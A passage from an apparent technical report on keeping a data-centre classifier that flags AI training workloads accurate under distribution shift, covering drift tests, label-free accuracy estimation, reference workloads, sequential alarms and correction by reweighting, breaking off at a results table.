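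The chi-squared test in the last row compares counts by adding up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over every cell in a table of decisions. If the classifier flagged 70 of 1,000 workloads last month and 100 of 1,000 this month, the expected number with no change is 85 in each month. The statistic is 5.8, below the 6.6 needed for an alarm at the 1% level. With twice as many workloads and the same percentages, it would be 11.6, enough for an alarm. The test ignores how close each score was to the threshold, which a test on scores would take into account.

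A change in the share of flagged workloads has several possible causes, because that share depends on prevalence and on both error rates:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging gives an estimate of prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 10% of workloads. If recall is still 99% and the false-positive rate is still 3%, prevalence is 0.07 ÷ 0.96, or 7.3%. But if a software update has raised the false-positive rate to 10%, prevalence is zero and every flag is wrong. Other combinations of recall, false-positive rate and prevalence would also produce a 10% flag rate.

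| Recall | False-positive rate | Implied prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 7.3% | 72% |
| 99% | 5% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 99% | 7% | 3.3% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 3% | 10.4% | 73% |

Unlabelled data alone cannot decide between these rows. Collecting more of it would only establish more precisely that the classifier flags 10% of workloads.

If only prevalence has changed, the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for training and for other workloads. If no mixture fits, something else has changed. A good fit doesn't prove that only prevalence has changed, because a new kind of inference could produce the same scores as training. The formula can also sometimes show that at least one of the assumed error rates is out of date. For example, those rates would imply a negative prevalence if the share flagged dropped to 2%.

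### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this result. Even someone who knew the old data perfectly and exactly how often each new input occurs could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption that fixes P(y|x). Assuming covariate shift is enough if the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones, and so is assuming label shift. But the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data, so no single method is right in both cases for a provider that doesn't know which applies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related problem, finding that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(x) but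 don't show which labels go with those inputs.

In the extreme case, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, so no statistic that depends only on the inputs can detect the change. This would happen if a regulator decided that fine-tuning no longer counts as training. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested such changes, and none of its monitoring measures moved at all.

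Methods for estimating accuracy therefore have to assume something about how the data has changed. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives each labelled old example a weight of P<sub>new</sub>(x) ÷ P<sub>old</sub>(x), so that inputs that have become more common count for more, and then calculates accuracy on the weighted examples. This doesn't work for inputs that never occurred in the old data, such as the first workloads on a new type of chip, because there are no old examples of them to weight.

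Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chose. The simplest uses average confidence as the estimate of accuracy. Garg and colleagues refined this with average thresholded confidence (ATC). If the classifier is wrong on 2% of labelled old examples, ATC finds the confidence level that 2% of those examples fall below, then estimates the new error rate as the share of new examples below that level. They compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that uses the disagreement between two separately trained models. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

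| Image collection and change | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

A new subtype here is something like a dog breed missing from the training photographs. ATC did best in every row, but its errors on new subtypes are too large for its estimates to be much use. A new training method is also a new subtype of a known class, so a provider should expect the estimate to be least reliable when training methods change, which is when the provider most needs it.

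Confidence can also stay high when accuracy falls sharply, as in the chip upgrade example. Suppose the classifier's score on the old chip equals the true probability that a workload is training. Its average confidence there is 97.7%, the same as its accuracy. On the new chip, average confidence is still 96.6% and ATC estimates an accuracy of about 96%, but the true accuracy is 60% because the classifier labels most inference as training with high confidence. Simpler checks work much better here. The KS test on power detects the upgrade almost immediately, and the share of workloads flagged as training jumps from 50% to 90%.

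Newer methods still need an assumption, but a different one. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method based on optimal transport, a way of measuring how far one distribution must move to match another. Most of the transport method's errors were below 0.1, and they didn't grow as the detector's predicted classes moved away from their original mix. However, the method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, and a data centre's mix can change a lot. When nearly all workloads are inference, an error of 0.1 is also the difference between a false-positive rate of 3% and one of 13%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It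 considers cases in which the population and the quality of the data change together, as can happen when a chip upgrade brings new customers and new sensors.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A statistically significant change may not make the classifier less accurate. Suppose that more efficient software lowers the average power of inference on the old chip from 400 W to 350 W. With training and inference equally common, D is 0.19, well above the alarm level for 1,000 workloads. But inference is now further below the 500 W threshold, so the false-positive rate falls from 2.3% to 0.1%. In one real example, Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a clear difference between photographs of the same objects from two ranges of angles, although the classifier was just as accurate on both.

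To judge whether a change is harmful, they suggested labelling the examples that the domain classifier scores as newest and checking the main classifier on those. This needs far fewer labels than checking every example. Several later methods try to judge harm without any labels.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between plausible versions of the same model to detect failures. Their method, D3M, trains a neural network whose last layer represents a range of possible classifiers instead of one. It then takes many small samples of familiar data, draws alternative sets of answers for each sample, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. The provider calculates the same figure for new data, and D3M raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the figures for familiar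 data.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. After training on records from before 2018, the model lost little or no accuracy on later ones, and D3M raised few alarms compared with older tests. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups, accuracy fell and all the methods detected the change. On a harder image test, with 50 new samples, D3M detected a harmful change 74% of the time, while a test on the classifier's outputs detected it 12% of the time. D3M was less dependable on a small heart-disease dataset, where its detection rate with 50 samples averaged 69% but varied widely between runs (standard deviation 33 points).

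D3M requires a model that learns by gradient descent, so it would need adapting for workload classifiers that use random forests. It might also miss the chip upgrade, because models trained on the same old-chip data would probably all make the same mistake and so wouldn't disagree.

Other researchers have changed what the test measures. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen below accuracy on a labelled test set, without estimating the new accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) scores the expected benefit of retraining to help decide whether to retrain. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) considers an organisation that can use the results of many past labelled checks to interpret new, unlabelled data. For a workload classifier, this would help most with changes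 that resemble earlier ones, such as routine driver updates.

These methods still depend on assumptions about the classifier or the shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring without any labels relies on hard-to-check assumptions about calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) and typically needs many samples. Its method therefore adds a small number of true labels. Deliberately disguising workloads can also change the data, and none of these tests shows whether a change was intentional.

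### Workloads that fit no known class

Open-set classification gives the provider another warning sign, the share of workloads that the classifier can't place in any known class. The most detailed test on data-centre telemetry comes from *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024). It used 2021 power readings from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to sort jobs by how their power draw changed over time.

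Their system takes one power reading per second from each node. It averages the readings over ten-second intervals, uses the scheduler's logs to find which nodes ran each job, and averages again across those nodes. It then divides each job into four equal periods and calculates 186 features. Most count the rises and falls in power within set size ranges, from 25–50 W up to 2,000–3,000 W. A neural network condenses the 186 features into 10.

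Nobody had labelled the jobs, so the researchers created classes by clustering, which groups jobs with similar features. They clustered about 200,000 jobs and discarded clusters that had fewer than 50 jobs or mixed different patterns. This left 119 classes containing about 60,000 jobs in total. They used these jobs to train an open-set classifier and a closed-set one, which always chooses a known class.

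The open-set classifier learns a central point for each class. Training pulls jobs towards the centre of their own class and away from the others. The classifier labels a new job "unknown" if even the nearest centre is farther away than a cut-off distance. If the cut-off is too short, it rejects familiar jobs, and if it is too long, it assigns new kinds of job to known classes. Accuracy in the study was highest with a cut-off between these extremes.

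The researchers trained the classifiers on the first months of data and tested them on later jobs to see how their performance changed over time. The closed-set figures cover jobs from classes the classifier had learned, and the open-set figures cover how it handled classes it had not learned.

| Months of training data | Known classes | Closed-set, next month | Closed-set, next three months | Open-set, next month | Open-set, next three months |
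|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 71% | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 80 | 81% | 66% | 86% | 85% |
| 6 | 96 | 82% | 64% | 89% | 89% |
| 9 | 96 | 92% | 49% | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 118 | 58% | – | 85% | – |

The open-set figures hold up well over three months, while the closed-set ones fall steeply. Recognising new classes would not have kept the system accurate, because it also made more mistakes on classes it had been trained on. The drop to 49% is the least certain figure, since a year allows only one nine-month training period followed by a three-month test.

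The number of known classes on a single machine more than doubled during the year. Some of that growth came from rare jobs that took a while to appear. Even so, it suggests that a list of classes built from one month's data will be badly incomplete.

These scores probably overstate how well the system would handle all of Summit's jobs. About 70% of the jobs that went into the clustering fell outside the 119 classes, so the accuracy figures leave out the small, mixed and unusual cases that are hardest to classify.

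Karimi and colleagues designed a routine for adding classes, in which they rerun the clustering every three or four months on the jobs that the classifier marked as unknown. If a large new cluster appears, an expert from the facility looks at its power profiles and decides whether they are similar enough to form a class. If so, both classifiers need retraining with the new class included. The researchers hope to automate the expert's part eventually, but they kept a person involved because they had no true labels to check the clusters against.

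A provider could use the same routine to notice new kinds of AI workload, with a sudden rise in unknowns as a useful alarm. But the number of unknowns would also rise if a chip upgrade moved familiar jobs away from their old centres. The routine would miss new workloads, such as the generation phase of reinforcement learning, that resemble old ones.

The classes on Summit describe the shape and level of a job's power draw, which the researchers grouped under headings such as "compute-intensive". They also have no direct connection to training and inference. A provider that found a cluster of unknown jobs would learn that many workloads now behave in a similar, unfamiliar way. To find out whether they are training, the provider would still have to ask the customers or compare the cluster with workloads of known class.

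## Measuring accuracy with a small number of known workloads

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, a provider needs workloads whose true class it knows. A few hundred are enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy if the provider chooses them well and counts them correctly.

### Where true labels come from

The table lists four sources of labels.

| Source | Main cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
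| Reference workloads run by the provider | Chip time, engineers' time | Smaller and more uniform than customers' jobs |
| Customer declarations | A form for each large job | Mistaken or outdated answers |
| Follow-up enquiries | Staff time, customers' patience | Mostly flagged or doubtful cases |
| Partial re-execution | Trusted chips, stored data, access to code | Leaves out customers who refuse and jobs that don't reproduce |

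A reference workload is a job of known class that the provider runs on purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, of which there may be only a few, and then collect labelled telemetry on each. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data. Running 300 one-hour jobs on eight chips takes only 2,400 chip-hours, but a frontier training run on 60,000 chips for 90 days takes about 130 million, so reference workloads have to represent such runs with much smaller or shorter jobs.

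Declarations cover the jobs that customers really run. But an honest customer may define "training" differently from the regulator, or change plans after filling in the form. A declaration usually describes a whole job, while the classifier may label 30-second windows from single chips. A customer could correctly declare a reinforcement learning job as "training", even though that label is doubtful for the chips that only generate text. A follow-up enquiry can clear this up, but it takes staff time, so providers tend to save enquiries for cases that already look suspicious.

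*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a stronger check called partial re-execution. A developer hands over its code, data and training checkpoints. The checker picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's. For inference, the checker reruns a random sample of prompts. A physics simulation can also be rerun between two saved states. Cryptocurrency mining is even easier to check, because anyone can verify its outputs almost immediately without repeating the work.

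Repeating one segment takes little compute compared with the whole run. If a job uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, one segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, or 0.05% of the total. Storing the data and building a secure cluster that both sides trust with the developer's secrets cost more. Results can differ slightly between chip models, and even between two runs on the same chip. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove the random variation between runs with little overhead for inference, and they cite training experiments in which it was small. To use the result as a label, the provider must also match the repeated segment to the chips and times in its telemetry.

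### Why checking flagged workloads is not enough

Suppose a provider investigates only the workloads its classifier flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 workloads, the classifier flagged 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 other workloads. The investigators could calculate precision (16%) from those 590 cases, but they would not find the five missed runs. If the classifier had missed 95 training runs instead of five, their findings would be the same, although recall would be 50% instead of 95%.

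Statisticians call this verification bias. It also occurs in medicine, when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test.

Malware detection shows how large the hidden loss can be. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later apps from a collection of about a million. The table gives their results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. The last column applies the precision formula to their average error rates, assuming 10% of apps are malware.

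| Apps tested | Malware missed | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 80% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 75% |

A team that investigated only flagged apps would see precision fall by five points while the share of malware the classifier missed rose from almost none to nearly two-thirds. The miss rate varied a lot from year to year, but the false-positive rate stayed low. A workload classifier could fail in the same way if a new training method produced telemetry that resembled inference.

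### How many runs a test needs

Reference training runs measure recall directly, because every run that the classifier doesn't flag is a miss. If it misses none of n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value m that satisfies:

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

At any higher miss rate, a result with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time. For 300 runs, m is 0.99%. With no misses, m is roughly 3 ÷ n, so 100 runs give a bound of about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One miss in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

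Random audits of customers' unflagged workloads are much less efficient. In the example above, 9,410 workloads went unflagged. If the provider audited 300 of them at random and found no training, up to 1% of the 9,410, or about 94 workloads, could still be missed training runs. Recall could then be anywhere from about 50% to 100%.

The provider can do better by concentrating its audits on workloads that scored just below the threshold. If it audits half of those and a twentieth of the rest, each miss it finds counts as two in the first group and 20 in the second. It still has to audit some workloads with very low scores, because a classifier can give a very low score to a workload it should flag after a change in chips or training methods.

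A provider that tests regularly needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The table shows how often two such rules would trigger an alarm at different levels of recall.

| True recall | 100 runs, alarm at 4 misses | 300 runs, alarm at 8 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1% |
| 97% | 35% | 68% |
| 95% | 74% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | almost always |

With 100 runs, the test reliably detects a fall in recall to 90% but fails to detect a fall to 95% about a quarter of the time. Setting the alarm at three misses would detect 88% of falls to 95%, but would also trigger it 8% of the time when recall was still 99%.

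Measuring the false-positive rate requires separate reference runs of inference and other non-training computing, usually more of them than of training. Suppose the normal rate is 3% and the provider raises an alarm when at least eight of 100 runs are wrongly flagged. If the rate rose to 5%, this test would detect the change only 13% of the time. That increase can badly reduce precision when training is rare. To detect it 90% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider needs about 1,100 runs.

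### Counting runs, not windows

Like the two-sample tests, these calculations need independent results, so the provider should count runs instead of windows. The classifier may well get all the windows from a run right or all of them wrong. If so, a perfect score on 30 windows from each of ten runs gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, instead of the 1% that 300 independent windows would give.

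Repeated runs of one program show little beyond how the classifier handles that program. *Deriving Workload Expectations* (Fullop and Layman, Cray User Group, 2020) compared repeated jobs on supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and found that many workloads produced nearly identical telemetry each time. A better collection of workloads varies the model, framework, batch size, number format and training method, following what customers use as closely as the provider can tell.

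A single disturbance can also affect several runs at once. Fullop and Layman noticed that one workload's runs all had a similar dip in load, at different points in each run. The dips coincided in clock time, so something outside the jobs caused them. Spreading reference runs across days and machines makes it less likely that one such event will distort the whole test.

### Testing a stream of results

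A provider that runs a few reference workloads each day doesn't have to wait for a batch of 100. Sequential tests update after every result. One of the best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which comes from factory quality control. The provider chooses an acceptable miss rate p<sub>0</sub> and a worse rate p<sub>1</sub> that it wants to detect. After each run, it updates a running total S:

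S<sub>new</sub> = max(0, S<sub>old</sub> + w)

where w = ln(p<sub>1</sub> ÷ p<sub>0</sub>) after a miss and w = ln((1 − p<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) after a correct answer.

With p<sub>0</sub> at 1% and p<sub>1</sub> at 5%, a miss adds 1.609 and a correct answer subtracts 0.0412. Dividing both by 0.0412 gives a points system where a miss adds 39 points and a correct answer removes one. The total never falls below zero, so a long record of correct answers can't offset later misses.

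Suppose the alarm goes off at 100 points. Starting from zero, three misses trigger it if no more than 17 correct answers come between the first and the third. At 99% recall, a false alarm occurs about once every 3,900 runs. If recall falls to 95%, the alarm takes about 90 runs to go off. The 100-run batch test takes 135 runs on average, even if the fall happens just as a batch begins, but its false alarms are rarer (one every 5,400 runs). The sequential test is especially useful after a severe failure, because its alarm would usually go off after about ten runs if recall fell to 70%.

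Two newer tests don't require the provider to choose p<sub>1</sub>. DDM (drift detection method) calculates the error rate p over all n results so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). It stores p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and an alarm at three. DDM reacts more slowly after a long good record because old results stay in the average. If recall falls from 99% to 95% after 1,000 runs, the alarm comes about 170 runs later, compared with about 360 if the same drop happens after 5,000 runs.

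ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by discarding old results. It splits a window of recent results at many different points, compares the error rates before and after each point, and drops the older results if the rates differ by more than chance would explain. Testing so many points requires a strict threshold, so ADWIN can need several hundred results or more to detect a fall in accuracy from 99% to 95%. It is better suited to a steady supply of customer declarations than to a few reference runs a day.

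None of these tests corrects for how the provider obtained its labels. If the labels come only from investigations of flagged workloads, even a perfect sequential test could monitor precision but not recall.

### Separate results for each chip and software version

A single overall score can hide a failure that affects only some machines. Suppose 90 of 100 reference runs use an old chip, where recall is still 99%, and ten use a new chip, where recall is 70%. Overall recall is 96%, and an alarm set at four misses would go off 57% of the time. If the provider tested the new chip separately, with an alarm set at two misses in ten runs, it would detect the problem 85% of the time. If recall on the new chip were really 99%, the false alarm rate would be only 0.4%.

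The same applies to drivers, frameworks and serving systems. Reference workloads are useful here because the provider chooses the software itself.

But ten runs can detect only large drops in accuracy. If accuracy on the new chip fell to 95%, ten runs would set off that alarm only 9% of the time. Testing 20 combinations of chip and software with 100 runs each takes 2,000 runs. With a 2% false-alarm rate per test, about a third of testing rounds would include at least one false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to run a small test on every combination and a larger one wherever something has just changed.

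### Testing in date order

Dividing the results by date matters just as much, and the best-known demonstration comes from malware research. Researchers often test classifiers with cross-validation, in which they split the data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. When the data covers several years, the classifier learns from apps released after some of the test apps. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training data usually includes relatives of the test apps that wouldn't have been available in practice.

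*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested three published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. These were Drebin, MaMaDroid and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The paper compared cross-validation with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for Drebin and DeepDrebin on 259,230 apps from five years. The newest of these tests, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), used apps from 2013 to 2025. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

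| Study | Classifier | Mixed dates or same period | Later apps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Kamol and colleagues | LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.40, then 0.36 |

The two figures in the last cell are scores for a shorter and a longer gap between training and testing, based on features of each app's code and settings. Adding features of the app's behaviour and internal structure raised the score for the longer gap to 0.48 but made no difference for the shorter one, so measuring more features may slow the decline without preventing it.

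Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All the training data must be older than all the test data. Both classes must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to recognise dates instead of malware. A workload classifier would have the same problem if the provider recorded training before a driver update and inference after it. Finally, the test must contain a realistic share of malware. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even when the training data was older than the test data.

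They also proposed a single measure of how well a classifier lasts, called area under time (AUT). It averages a score f, such as F1, over N periods:

AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.70, and so do scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, although the first classifier declined gradually and the second failed suddenly. The provider should therefore keep the monthly scores as well as the AUT, since a sudden fall is much easier to trace to a particular update.

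The size of these falls doesn't carry over to workload classifiers. Malware authors have strong reasons to keep changing their programs, and Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows and PDF malware. The ranking of methods was also unstable, with DeepDrebin holding up best over the original three years but Drebin doing better over five. Workload classifiers still need to be tested in date order, because customers' software and models also change in related steps. The date-ordered tests on Summit's power data, described earlier, showed steep falls even though malware wasn't involved. A test that leaves out one chip shows only the effect of new hardware, while a date-ordered test includes everything that changed in the meantime.

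### Running the same program again

A varied, up-to-date collection of reference workloads is best for measuring accuracy, but it isn't ideal for finding out why accuracy changed. For that, the provider can keep a few programs unchanged and run them regularly, as Fullop and Layman proposed for supercomputers. Because a benchmark job (a standard program for testing performance) stays the same, a move from one class to another means something in the system has changed. They recommend running these jobs particularly after updates to the system or its programming tools.

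Their evidence is preliminary. They trained a neural network to summarise how each job's telemetry changed over time, then grouped jobs with similar summaries. This method sorted all the test jobs correctly, but the test covered only three types of job, with two to five jobs of each type. Their chart of a benchmark changing after a system change used made-up data. They also warn that the network tends to assign unfamiliar jobs to an existing group, so a changed benchmark could stay in its old class until the provider retrains the network.

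The classifier's scores can show the effect of an update before any workload is classified differently. Suppose the provider runs 20 fixed training programs before and after a driver update. If the update had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and at least 15 of the 20 would fall only 2% of the time. Counting misclassified programs would not detect such a drop if all 20 still scored above the threshold, as they might.

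Fixed programs can also help to show why accuracy has fallen. If the classifier's scores on them drop after an update, the provider should check the hardware, the driver and the measuring software. If those scores stay the same but the classifier starts to miss newer reference workloads, the more likely cause is a change in how people train models.

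## Correcting a classifier after a shift

Different shifts need different corrections, and the wrong correction can make a classifier less accurate. The table matches each kind of shift to the easiest correction that can work.

| What changed | What the provider needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The share of workloads in each class (label shift) | The new shares | Adjust the scores |
| The mix of familiar inputs (covariate shift) | Unlabelled new telemetry | Reweight the old examples and retrain |
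| Inputs outside the old range, a new class, or what an input indicates (concept shift) | Labelled workloads from the new conditions | Retrain on them |

### Adjusting scores to a new prevalence

Under label shift, each class produces the same telemetry as before, so the provider can keep the classifier and correct its scores. For an old score s, the corrected score is:

new score = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

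where a = new prevalence ÷ old prevalence and b = (1 − new prevalence) ÷ (1 − old prevalence).

Suppose training made up 50% of the workloads used to build the classifier but makes up 1% now. Then a is 0.02 and b is 1.98, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.01, and only an old score above 0.99 stays above 0.5. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold. In the earlier power example, the threshold moves from 500 W to about 557 W.

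"Old prevalence" means a class's share of the training data, which may never have matched its real share. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023) built models to predict failures in data centres. Failures made up 1.5% and 0.05% of cases in two of their three datasets, so they removed ordinary cases from the training data until there were ten for every failure. A model trained this way overstates the chance of failure unless its scores are corrected.

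The provider can estimate the new shares without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the earlier two-class calculation to any number of classes. Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Take this invented matrix:

| Classifier's answer | Training | Inference | Other |
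|---|---|---|---|
| "Training" | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| "Inference" | 4% | 95% | 3% |
| "Other" | 1% | 2% | 95% |

If the classifier now labels 12.0% of workloads as training, 67.5% as inference and 20.5% as other, the true shares must be 10%, 70% and 20%. This works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix is invertible. The matrix would not be invertible if, for example, the classifier gave the same mix of labels for two of the classes.

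Another method, expectation-maximization (EM), uses the scores themselves. It corrects every score using a first guess at the new shares, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends first calibrating the scores on held-out labelled data, so that about 70% of workloads scoring 0.7 are training runs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), this combination did better in experiments than retraining the classifier with weights based on the confusion matrix.

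Both methods depend on label shift being the only change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM also needs the classifier to be reasonably accurate on the new data, a condition that later work rarely mentions. In the earlier chip upgrade example, half the workloads are still training, but the share flagged as training rises from 50% to 90%. The confusion matrix method would treat the whole rise as growth in training's share of workloads, which it would estimate at 92%. Correcting the scores to match that estimate would lower the threshold from 500 W to about 469 W and raise the share of inference wrongly flagged from 80% to 90%.

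The estimate also goes out of date. In Lyu and colleagues' data, the share of jobs that failed on a Google cluster varied between 0.5% and 3% from day to day, with no regular cycle.

### Reweighting old examples

When only the mix of familiar inputs has changed, the old labels are still correct but the examples are in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting, introduced earlier as a way to estimate accuracy, can also correct the classifier. During retraining, the provider counts an error on each old example w(x) times:

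w(x) = P<sub>new</sub>(x) ÷ P<sub>old</sub>(x)

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the weighted error on old examples is an unbiased estimate of the error under the new conditions, because P<sub>old</sub>(x) × w(x) = P<sub>new</sub>(x). When there are many features, the domain classifier described earlier is a practical way to estimate the weights. If the provider trained that classifier on equal amounts of old and new data and it gives an example a probability d of being new, the example's weight is d ÷ (1 − d).

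Suppose a provider has 1,000 labelled workloads, 900 from an old chip and 100 from a new one, and the proportions in the data centre then reverse. Reweighting the examples to match the new proportions gives each old-chip example a weight of 1/9 and each new-chip example a weight of 9. Most of the information then comes from only 100 examples. The effective sample size, a common measure of this loss, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls from 1,000 to 123. If only ten of the 1,000 examples came from the new chip and that chip now ran 99% of workloads, the effective sample size would be about 10.

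*Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) describes this pattern, in which most weights shrink towards zero and the rest become huge. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single example can dominate the result. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, a method that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000. With λ = 0.5, the ten new-chip examples carry half the total weight instead of 99%, and the effective sample size rises from 10 to 40. The classifier is then less sensitive to individual examples but fits a mix of workloads that the data centre doesn't have. The survey also recommends applying the weights when comparing settings by cross-validation, since ordinary cross-validation favours settings that suit the old mix.

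Weighting fails altogether if the old data contains nothing from the new chip, because P<sub>old</sub>(x) is then zero for inputs from that chip and there are no examples to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines the "support" of a dataset as the combinations of input and class that can occur in it. Weighting can only change how much examples within the old support count.

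Leaving the chip type out of the inputs doesn't help. The average training run on the new chip draws 840 W, which fewer than one in a million training runs reached on the old chip. Nearly all of the provider's old examples at 560 W are training, whereas most workloads at 560 W on the new chip are inference. Giving those old examples more weight would therefore reinforce the classifier's mistake of labeling inference as training.

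*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) presents a method that weights the new workloads as well as the old ones, and reports a larger effective sample size than ordinary reweighting gives. The method still assumes that P(y|x) hasn't changed.

### Choosing which workloads to label

A simple correction may need few new labels. In the power example, suppose the provider labels 20 training and 20 inference workloads on the new chip and sets the threshold halfway between their two averages. That threshold would fall between 678 W and 722 W about 95% of the time. Even at the ends of that range, the average of the two error rates would be 2.8%, compared with 2.3% at the ideal 700 W. A classifier with 166 features has much more to relearn, so it needs more examples and more varied ones.

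A common way to reduce the number of labels needed is to label only the workloads the classifier is least certain about, because those labels should improve it the most. This works badly after a large shift. On the old chip, scores between 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to readings between about 472 W and 528 W. On the new chip, about 22% of inference falls in that range and almost no training does. The provider would collect dozens of labels, all of them "inference", and learn nothing about the range from 528 W to 840 W, where the new threshold belongs, because the classifier is confident there even when it is wrong.

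Spreading the labels across the new data is safer. The provider can group the new workloads by similarity and label a few from each group. Experts do this when they review clusters of unknown jobs in Karimi and colleagues' routine for Summit. One label can then stand for hundreds of jobs if the group contains only one class. The provider should still label some workloads chosen at random, in case the grouping is misleading.

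*On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) tested models that predict a GPU's power draw from other telemetry. Models trained on telemetry from one language model, Granite, worked about as well on another, Llama, but made larger errors on a stress test and on plain matrix multiplication. Variety therefore matters when choosing reference runs for a workload classifier, and a hundred runs of similar programs would be a poor use of the labelling budget.

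Labelling could improve accuracy substantially. Rahman and Tajdari report that when the training data included runs from a GPU model, the classifier was 100% accurate on ordinary runs from that model that were left out of training. This was true for every GPU model they tested.

### Retraining, updating or adding

With new labels, a provider can retrain the classifier from scratch, adjust the existing one, or build another and combine the two. Lyu and colleagues compared these options on three public datasets. Two contain job records, 627,000 from a Google cluster and 701,000 from an Alibaba cluster with more than 6,500 GPUs. For these, the classifiers predicted from a job's first five minutes whether it would fail. The third contains 41 million weekly disk summaries from the storage company Backblaze, and the classifiers predicted errors in the following week.

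They divided the Google data into days, the Alibaba data into weeks and the Backblaze data into months. The models started with the first half of the data and then had to predict each later period. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve) for random forests. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Strategy | Google | Backblaze | Alibaba |
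|---|---|---|---|
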